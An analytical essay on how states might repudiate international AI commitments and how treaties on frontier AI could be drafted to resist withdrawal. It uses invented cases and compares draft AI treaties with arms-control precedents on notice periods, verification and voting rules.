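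A denial would leave the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons in place. Biden and Xi also stressed at that meeting the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", according to the White House account in BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). That phrase is too general to replace a rule about military operations. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, warned in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. A denial would remove the only publicly known US-China understanding on that subject, even if it broke no law.

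### One abstention under three charters

In this invented case, twelve states have founded a body to manage the risks of frontier AI. It adopts a limit on training compute, the amount of calculation a developer uses to train one model. Eleven delegates vote for the limit. The twelfth, from Avaria, abstains without explanation, and the next morning Avaria's prime minister announces that his country rejects the limit. The delegate had proper credentials and followed her instructions, so whether Avaria is bound depends on the body's charter.

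If the charter makes decisions binding on all members, Avaria is bound. It accepted that risk when it joined, and the prime minister's speech has no more effect than a speech against a Security Council resolution. He can ask the members to amend the limit, or challenge it in court if the charter allows that. He can also withdraw Avaria from the body if the charter permits, but the limit would normally apply until the notice period ends.

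A small change in the voting rule would reverse this result. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) can adopt binding decisions, but under article 6 of its founding convention, these do not bind a member that abstained. If the AI body had copied that rule, Avaria's abstention would have been enough to exempt it from the limit, and the prime minister would have had no commitment to repudiate.

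Suppose the charter lets a member opt out within 90 days. The prime minister made his announcement in time, but it may not be enough, because opt-out clauses typically require formal notice to the organisation. Without that notice, a speech to Avaria's reporters could have as little effect abroad as Rwanda's decree on its treaty reservations. A letter to the body's secretariat within the 90 days would be enough. It would not need to explain the abstention or claim that the delegate had made a mistake.

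The international whaling convention has a similar procedure, with an initial objection period of 90 days. When the whaling commission voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling, Norway objected in time, and it still hunts whales commercially. Iceland did not object. It left the convention in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the ban, but several members refused to accept the reservation. If Avaria's prime minister makes his speech but does not send the letter, his country could be bound, as Iceland was, by a rule its leader has publicly rejected.

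An opt-out also affects the other members. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because they could fall behind. If Avaria has large data centres, its letter could lead other members to opt out before the 90 days are over.

If the body can only make recommendations, the limit never bound Avaria, and the prime minister was free to reject it. He should still check whether the charter attaches any procedural duty to recommendations. Members of the International Labour Organization, for example, must put its recommendations before their national authorities, usually within a year, although they need not adopt them. Under a similar rule, Avaria could refuse the limit but would have to let its parliament consider it first.

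### A testing institute makes a promise

In another invented case, the state of Corland has a public institute that tests new AI models for dangerous abilities before developers release them. In January its director writes to the government of Delmar: "From 1 March we will send you our full safety results on every frontier model at least 30 days before its release." Delmar had planned to start its own large training run in February. It postpones the run until May to see first how a comparable model from Corland performed, and pays $30 million for computers that stand idle in the meantime. In late March, days before the first results are due, Corland's prime minister cancels the arrangement.

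The director holds none of the three offices, so Delmar must show that Corland authorised her to bind it. Testing AI models is plainly her field, but sharing confidential results with a foreign government is a separate power. Delmar would look for a law that lets the institute make arrangements with foreign governments, a minister's approval of the letter, or earlier promises she made that Corland treated as its own. If it finds none of these, the letter is probably the institute's own undertaking and does not bind Corland as a unilateral declaration.

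Delmar's other argument is estoppel. The director named the documents, the deadline and the starting date, so Delmar has a good case that she made a clear and definite representation. It would be stronger if she had repeated the promise, as British ministers did for decades in the Chagos case.

Delmar can also argue that relying on the letter cost it $30 million. The loss is easy to prove, but Delmar has to connect it to the promise. If its cabinet minutes record that ministers postponed the run because of the letter, the connection is strong. If they show that a chip shipment was late and the run could not have started in February anyway, Delmar lost nothing by trusting Corland.

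The legitimacy of Delmar's reliance is more doubtful. The director may hold the results only because private developers let her institute test their models, and those developers may have made her promise confidentiality. If Delmar knew this, it should have asked whether the developers had agreed to the sharing. It arguably should also have checked with the foreign ministry before spending $30 million on the basis of one letter from an agency head.

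Estoppel also requires authority, and Delmar has not shown that the director had it, so the claim fails in any case. The prime minister can cancel the arrangement. Delmar would have reason to feel badly treated, but it has no legal claim to the results or to its money.

Delmar's case would be stronger if, in January, Corland's foreign minister had forwarded the letter to Delmar with a note saying, "My government confirms the undertaking in the attached letter." The note would supply the missing authority. It would also make Delmar's reliance look much more reasonable, because the commitment would come from Corland's government and not just its institute. A court could well find that Corland had bound itself by a unilateral declaration, in which case Delmar would hardly need estoppel.

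The prime minister could still end the arrangement for the future, but not arbitrarily. The International Law Commission's commentary on revocation refers to addressees who have been led "detrimentally to change position or suffer some prejudice", which describes Delmar. Cancelling days before the first delivery, without notice or a reason, would be hard to defend. Corland would probably have to hand over the results Delmar had waited for or pay for the delay. The prime minister would have had a much better case if he had given six months' notice and delivered results until that period ended.

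### Companies hold the models

A repudiation may harm other states more, or be less visible, when the commitment is about frontier models. The rules on authority, intention and reliance are still the same for AI as for islands or nuclear tests. Arguably, AI raises no new problem, since arms control has long had to deal with private manufacturers, secret breaches and states that leave a treaty to build what it forbids.

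France could stop its nuclear tests by ordering its armed forces to stop, but a government that accepts a limit on training compute has to restrain companies, which in most countries requires a law. Its testing institute may also depend on the companies' cooperation. In 2024, for example, the US AI Safety Institute got access to new models through agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. If those firms withdrew, the US government would have no results from their new models to share.

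The lack of a domestic law is no excuse for breaking a treaty. A company's training run is not normally the state's own act, but the state may be in breach if it promised to prevent such runs and did nothing. Whether it is in breach depends largely on whether it promised a result or only reasonable efforts. A leader who dislikes the commitment may therefore never need to repudiate it in public. He can keep the necessary bill off the parliamentary timetable, or leave the regulator without staff, while insisting that his country supports the agreement. Other governments would find it harder to object to this than to a public repudiation, and harder to establish when the breach began.

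Companies can also rent computers abroad. On 16 November 2026 the United States tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times. If Avaria's limit covered only training on its own territory, a company there could obey Avarian law and still train its model in a country outside the agreement.

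States have made commitments that cover private industry before. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its members to pass laws that bind private persons, and its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. Frontier AI may be easier to oversee in one respect, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, while the chemical industry had to accept inspections at thousands of sites.

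### When nobody can see the breach

A treaty partner cannot react to a breach it does not know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides the problem of detecting breaches into separate tasks: locating the computers used for AI, checking that known computers are not running a large training job, and checking that the results of model evaluations are authentic. The last task matters to a state in Delmar's position, which needs to know that the test results it receives are the real ones.

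Each task leaves room for cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* examines how inspectors could find hidden weaknesses built into large numbers of chips, how they could account for computing work when a developer repeats operations, and how to protect whistleblowers from their own government. Protecting whistleblowers may be the hardest, because the government that would have to protect them is the one with something to hide.

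An open repudiation warns other states to protect themselves, while a secret breach lets a leader keep the benefits of their restraint. If verification is poor and the penalty for leaving openly is high, some leaders will stay in the agreement and cheat. States that suspect a breach would take countermeasures at their own risk, because those measures are unlawful if the breach turns out not to have happened.

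Reputation is a weaker safeguard for a frontier AI commitment. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that China and the members of NATO agree to a compute limit but have no technical means to enforce it. He expects that great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. But a breach does not damage a state's reputation until somebody discovers it. Finke adds that reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, which he regards as uncertain. A leader who believes that AI will soon make his country independent of its partners has less reason to care what they think of him.

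Secrecy was already a problem for the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which has no inspection system. The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining it, and the United States and Russia still accuse each other of violations. States have nevertheless kept the convention in force for half a century. This may be partly because most of them saw little military use for biological weapons, whereas few governments think the same of frontier AI.

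### What a state can do with its notice period

Notice periods protect the remaining parties by giving them time to adjust, but a state leaving an AI agreement may use that time to get ahead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges the common criticism that each member of an AI agreement would be too tempted to defect to gain a lead. It answers that verification makes it harder for a defector to build a large lead before the others notice, which reduces what the defector can expect to gain.

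That answer works less well for a state that leaves openly. Suppose Avaria gives a year's notice and obeys the compute limit to the last day. It can still build data centres, collect training data and improve its algorithms, unless the agreement covers these too. Finke makes a similar point about agreements with a fixed end date, where developers who do not expect a renewal can use the final months to prepare. The other members would see Avaria's preparations and probably start their own, so the limit might remain in force for a year while every member got ready to exceed it.

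Researchers disagree about how long the notice should be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, requires twelve months, during which the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. Finke recommends four months, which is short for a treaty. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28% had notice periods of four months or less. He chose four months because that is about the fastest developers have built a frontier data centre, and he wants members to be able to leave in time if a state outside the agreement is catching up.

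The proposals differ because they are meant to guard against different dangers. The draft treaty is concerned with a state leaving, so a long withdrawal period helps the remaining members. Finke is worried about an outsider, and a long period would hold back the members while the outsider built its data centre. Four months would give Delmar or any other remaining member very little time to respond to a powerful state's withdrawal, while twelve months would be a long wait with a rival outside the agreement.

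A leader might try to avoid giving notice by pleading a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke suggests that this ground might apply if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But article 62 covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who had read Finke's paper or considered which countries were not taking part would have foreseen this one.

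The harm a head start would do is uncertain. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, while Trump claimed in September that the lead was at least a year, according to CBS News. If such gaps open and close as companies copy one another, a member that falls a few months behind can recover. But if a brief breach could give one state a decisive advantage, the usual remedies would come too late. A court could order the state to delete a model trained in breach of its promise, but its engineers would still know how to build another. The hardware study treats such a decisive advantage as hypothetical, but suggests that if one were possible, an agreement enforced by the chips themselves would be more stable than one that relied on detecting breaches afterwards.

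An irreversible gain would have some precedent. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, three years after its disputed departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and protests and sanctions have not undone that. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, required two years' notice of withdrawal. Japan gave notice in December 1934, was free of the limits at the end of 1936, and laid down the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, in November 1937. By the time the ship was completed four years later, Japan's rivals were building their own. A training run takes months, so governments that waited for a departing state to start one would have far less time to catch up.

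## How can an AI agreement be written to withstand repudiation?

Negotiators can use the agreement itself to counter many of the arguments a leader might later make for repudiating it. Rules on who may sign make it harder to claim that an official had no authority, and a notice period rules out an immediate exit. Such clauses usually take longer to negotiate, reduce secrecy or make fewer states willing to join.

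Several proposed AI treaties show these choices. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. It would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation and put large clusters of AI chips under inspection. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a shorter draft treaty built around a similar ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty", under which governments would pause work on a model if public testing institutes found its risks unacceptable. Its list of main provisions does not cover signature, voting or exit.

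Governments are not negotiating over any of these texts. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the MIRI text on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law" and offer it as an illustration.

### Showing who may speak for the state

The simplest protection against a claim of missing authority is to require full powers, a document authorising a person to sign, from every signatory who isn't a head of state, head of government or foreign minister. In Miotti's draft, the signatories declare that they are "duly authorised", and the UN Secretary-General is the depositary, who keeps the treaty's records. The choice of depositary probably matters more than the declaration, because the Secretary-General's staff check full powers before they let a technology minister sign. The draft also requires ratification,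 which would make up for a faulty signature.

Depositing the treaty with the UN Secretary-General would prevent Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, from joining, because the UN does not treat it as a state. MIRI's draft suggests copying an arrangement from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party, but it has said it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

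MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an agreement of fifteen articles, none of which covers signature or ratification, although the text refers several times to its own entry into force. Governments would have to add such an article, or a later leader could argue that his state had never finished joining.

Authority also matters after the signing, when officials exchange notices and test results. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste requires each party to name a competent authority, and an exporting state may not let a shipment start until the importing state has consented in writing. An AI agreement could name a testing institute in the same way. In the hypothetical Corland case, such a clause would have given the institute's director the authority that the director lacked.

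Scholefield and colleagues would give such institutes the power to set the computing threshold and to decide whether a model is too dangerous. The drawback is that a president would hand a politically sensitive decision to an official he may later disagree with. Some governments would also have to choose which body to name. China, for example, had no official national institute in early 2025, and researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that shared the work.

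Another option is to make informal promises lapse unless someone confirms them. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body may change a training limit at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change ends after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it. Under a similar rule for ministers, a spoken assurance would count only if the named office confirmed it in writing within thirty days. If the United States and China had agreed on such a rule before Shenzhen, everyone would have known by late December whether the presidents' understanding counted. But a government could make a reassuring promise in a crisis and then quietly let it lapse.

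### Stating that the text is law

In 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum, which gave Ukraine assurances about its borders and security as it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. The memorandum has no clause on its legal status. In 2013 the United States said that a parallel memorandum with Belarus was not legally binding. The next year Ukraine registered its own memorandum with the UN as a treaty.

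A sentence stating whether the text was binding could have prevented that disagreement, though the parties might then have refused to sign. Treaties seldom include such a statement because their clauses on ratification and entry into force already show that they are binding. Political texts need an express clause more. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, in which European and North American states set out principles for their relations, includes a statement that it is not eligible for registration under article 102 of the UN Charter.

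The verbs in MIRI's draft could give a leader a minor opening to claim that the agreement was only political. The first article of the NPT, which MIRI took as its model, uses the phrase "undertakes not to transfer". In MIRI's version, each party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence, which sounds more like a description than a promise. Other articles use "shall", and the detailed duties would probably defeat the claim, but a lawyer would still change "does not" to "undertakes not to".

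Registering an AI agreement with the UN takes little effort, and a state cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before a UN body such as the ICJ. The NPT requires its depositary governments to register it. Registration also makes the text public, which could be awkward if it describes how inspectors look for hidden chips. The NPT's negotiators avoided a similar problem by leaving the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

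Domestic legislation makes a repudiation harder to carry out. Under MIRI's draft, each party would create or empower an agency to enforce the research ban and pass the laws needed to punish violations. If a president then repudiated the agreement, those laws would still bind companies until the legislature repealed them. But a treaty that depends on new laws takes longer to work, and a hostile legislature can block it at the start.

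### Three months or twelve

Exit clauses in arms control treaties follow the model of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. That treaty let a party leave on three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests (Hansard, *HC Deb 25 July 1963 vol 681 c1962*, 1963). The NPT's drafters added a requirement that a departing state also notify the UN Security Council and explain which events it has in mind (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004). The Chemical Weapons Convention follows the same pattern with 90 days' notice, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XVI*.

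| Text | Notice | Who receives it | Must the state give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 test-ban treaty | Three months | All parties | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | All parties and the Security Council | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | All parties, the convention's Executive Council, the depositary and the Security Council | Yes |
| Miotti's draft | Six months | The depositary | Yes |
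| MIRI's draft | Twelve months | The agreement's technical body | No |

Finke, who recommends four months for an AI agreement, gives the NPT's period as six months, but the treaty's own text says three.

The AI drafts have longer notice periods than the older treaties but weaker rules about who must be notified of a withdrawal. Neither requires notice to the Security Council. MIRI's draft also drops the requirement to state reasons, as does the book-website version in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article XV*. This is probably an oversight, since MIRI wants leaving to be difficult and a written explanation would not burden the remaining members. They could dispute it, and it may show whether the state is reacting to a rival's data centre or to an election at home.

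Lawyers disagree about how much conditions on withdrawal restrict a state. Joyner (2012), considering whether Iran could leave the NPT, counts it among the treaties that expressly let a party end its obligations unilaterally. Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, argue that the right is not unconditional. The treaty's withdrawal clause partly supports both views, because it requires extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject but lets each state decide whether they have occurred. A determined leader can therefore nearly always find an event to cite, though a government acting in good faith would feel bound by the condition.

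Negotiators can make an exit clause stricter by blocking withdrawal at certain times. Under the Paris climate agreement, a state cannot give notice of withdrawal during its first three years as a party. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. Because of this rule and the one-year notice period, the departure took effect only in November 2020. His successor brought the country back three months later. By the time of Trump's second withdrawal, the three-year block had expired.

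The 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons restricts withdrawal differently. A state must give twelve months' notice, but if it is a party to an armed conflict when the year ends, it stays bound until the conflict is over. This rule is demanding because a government would most want to leave such a treaty during a war. Finke notes that no state with nuclear weapons has signed the treaty. Those states have more basic objections to it than the exit clause, but a similar rule in a military AI agreement would give the states with the strongest armed forces another reason not to join.

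### Duties that outlast the exit

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides that a state that withdraws keeps its duties under other rules of international law, as FAS's *Article XVI* shows. Those rules include the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which separately bans the use of chemical weapons in war. The same provision in an AI agreement would preserve very little, because no older treaty restricts the training of AI models.

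MIRI's draft would therefore require a departing state, during the twelve-month notice period, to move its larger chip clusters and its advanced chip-making machines to a place abroad approved by the Executive Council, or to disable them permanently. This would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that they did not readily find a precedent that goes this far.

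The clause does not make exit depend on removing the chips, so a state could give notice, keep its chips and be outside the agreement after a year. It would have broken a duty that arose while it was a member, and would still owe performance, but the other states would be trying to enforce that duty against a non-member. A safer clause would let a withdrawal take effect only once inspectors certify that the chips are gone.

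Even then, the United States would have to surrender or destroy its largest data centres in order to leave, and it is hard to imagine the Senate consenting to that. A more modest clause might require a departing state to keep its existing chips under inspection for two years after it leaves. Nuclear trade offers some precedent. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged exporters to reserve a right to take back material and equipment if the buyer ends its inspection agreement.

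MIRI's draft also lets members take "Protective Actions", ranging from cyber operations to military strikes on AI hardware, against a state that tries to build superintelligence, including one that has withdrawn. The clause is legally doubtful. The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is hard to describe as an armed attack. The Charter also prevails over any conflicting treaty, so members cannot give themselves a right to bomb an outsider by agreement.

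### Answering a breach

When one party repudiates a treaty, the general rules let the others suspend it only under certain conditions. An agreement can specify more exactly what they may do. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 did this for a different threat, new warships built by countries that had not accepted its limits. A party that felt threatened by them could exceed its own limit after telling the other parties by how much, and they could then make proportionate increases.

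Finke's main worry is also an outsider catching up. A clause like the London one would let members raise a training limit step by step without anyone leaving the agreement, and it could also apply when a member breaks the limit. However, the clause risks giving governments a lawful way to restart the race, and one doubtful report about a secret data centre might be enough to trigger it.

Whatever response an agreement permits, someone has to decide whether a breach occurred. Miotti's draft leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means the parties choose, so a state accused of cheating can refuse to go to court. MIRI's draft sets faster deadlines, requiring an accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The Executive Council can then find a violation and call for sanctions, but it acts only by consensus, and its first members would be the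 United States and China. Either could block a finding against itself or an inspection of its own territory.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. An AI agreement could adopt this rule, though Washington and Beijing would each have to accept foreign inspectors at a rival's demand.

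Giving a court compulsory jurisdiction would prevent a state from judging its own case. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes jurisdiction compulsory for many disputes, which allowed Mauritius to take Britain to arbitration over the Chagos marine reserve. But governments may leave such a system when they lose. Mexico won a consular rights case against the United States at the ICJ in 2004, and in 2005 the United States withdrew from the protocol that let the court hear such disputes. Courts are also slow compared with a training run that lasts months, so the agreement should allow a judge to order a temporary halt within days.

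### Rules for votes

A fixed training limit would soon be out of date. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who want to revise computing thresholds as often as every couple of months, which is far too often for states to ratify each change. Most treaties with technical limits therefore leave such changes to a meeting or a committee, and the treaty has to specify whom that body's decisions bind.

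The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is strict because its parties can tighten the required cuts in listed chemicals even for those that vote no. If consensus fails, this takes a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change that the Executive Council recommends takes effect if no member objects within 90 days. If a member does object, the full conference decides. The whaling convention is the most lenient, since a state can exempt itself from a change by objecting.

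An opt-out window in an AI agreement is useful because leaders must raise their objections early and in writing. But it is risky for a training limit, because one opt-out may lead to several more, as in the Avaria case. A sensible compromise is to allow opt-outs from reporting rules but not from the training limit.

MIRI's draft goes further than the Montreal Protocol, because amendments take effect for all members once the Executive Council agrees on them. Brazil or India could be bound by a new duty that its delegates never voted on. Each would have legally consented to this by joining, but its next leader would have a strong argument for leaving, and some governments would probably refuse to join on these terms.

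Miotti's draft provides for a yearly conference in Geneva to review the limit but does not set a voting rule. MIRI's draft requires "consensus" without defining it, so if China abstained, the two governments could disagree about whether the Council had decided anything. The Law of the Sea Convention defines consensus, for one of its councils, as "the absence of any formal objection". Under that definition, China's abstention would not block the decision.

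### Binding or political?

Each of these clauses works best in a binding agreement, and such agreements take time. Diplomats negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for twelve years, and it came into force more than four years after it opened for signature in January 1993. A binding text may also fail to attract the states it needs. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States and China, never have. Miotti's draft would take effect after only two ratifications. That is quick, but the first two members might be countries with no large data centres.

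Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) that hard law makes promises more credible, but is harder to negotiate than soft law and restricts governments more. They argue that soft law suits subjects that governments do not yet understand well, because governments can adjust as they learn. Frontier AI is such a subject, and several researchers reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues think a treaty is not feasible soon. These researchers would start with declarations and voluntary standards, which might lead to binding rules later.

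Scholefield and colleagues nevertheless prefer a treaty, because the danger is severe and crosses borders. They cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms. An AI safety treaty would be closer to arms control than to trade, so this finding is only partly encouraging. It also suggests that a binding treaty without inspections or penalties may not do much better than a declaration.

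Easy exit is not always a weakness. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties since 1945 and argued that exit clauses can work as insurance, because a government that knows it can leave may be more willing to join and to accept demanding terms. Finke adds that a state with too little freedom under an agreement becomes more likely to violate it. But he would leave out a withdrawal clause if no state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

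Governments can also combine the two forms. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties first and leaves specific ones to later protocols. Finke proposes a variation for AI in which the training limit would bind from the start, for five years, while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to relax the limit. MIRI imagines a slower path, with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders first, then advance notice of large training runs, and finally binding limits.

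A gradual approach is most likely to fail when it has to move to the next stage. The United States joined the 1992 climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which contained the emission targets. An AI declaration could stall similarly, and the next president could drop it without legal consequences. A better approach would make a few checkable duties binding early, such as notifying other members of large training runs and giving six months' notice before leaving, even if the limits themselves remain political commitments for some years. A government gives up little by accepting those duties, and a leader who wanted to repudiate the arrangement would at least have to warn the others.

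### When a powerful state decides to leave

Treaty clauses work least well against the states that matter most. The NPT requires a withdrawing state to notify the Security Council so that the Council can respond, but the United States and China can veto any response to their own departure. North Korea has no veto, but it still had years to act. Ford notes in an article for the Fletcher Forum that the Council took no action until the country's first nuclear test. He argues that a shortage of ideas did not cause the failure to deter withdrawals, since several governments and Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of nuclear inspections, had made detailed proposals.

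A great power may also ignore the exit clause. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed withdrawal on three months' notice. Russia instead announced in 2023 that it was "suspending" its participation, a step the treaty did not provide for. The United States called this legally invalid, but it could not make Russia readmit inspectors, and the treaty has since expired. Drafters of an AI agreement could add a rule that treats such a suspension as notice of withdrawal, which would settle the legal position but would not restore inspections.

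MIRI's researchers concede that barriers to exit are hard to make effective, but describe some physical ones. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's chip clusters that could permanently shut them down. New chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working, so a state that left the agreement would gradually lose its computing power. Members could also keep their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them after a withdrawal.

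These measures would not depend on a court or on the departing leader's respect for law. But each government would give a rival the means to cripple its AI industry over a false alarm or an unrelated quarrel, and hackers might also use the switches. A state that planned to leave could also start making chips without the locks before it gave notice. The drafters left all three measures out of the agreement, and they acknowledge that the political will for even the milder version does not yet exist.
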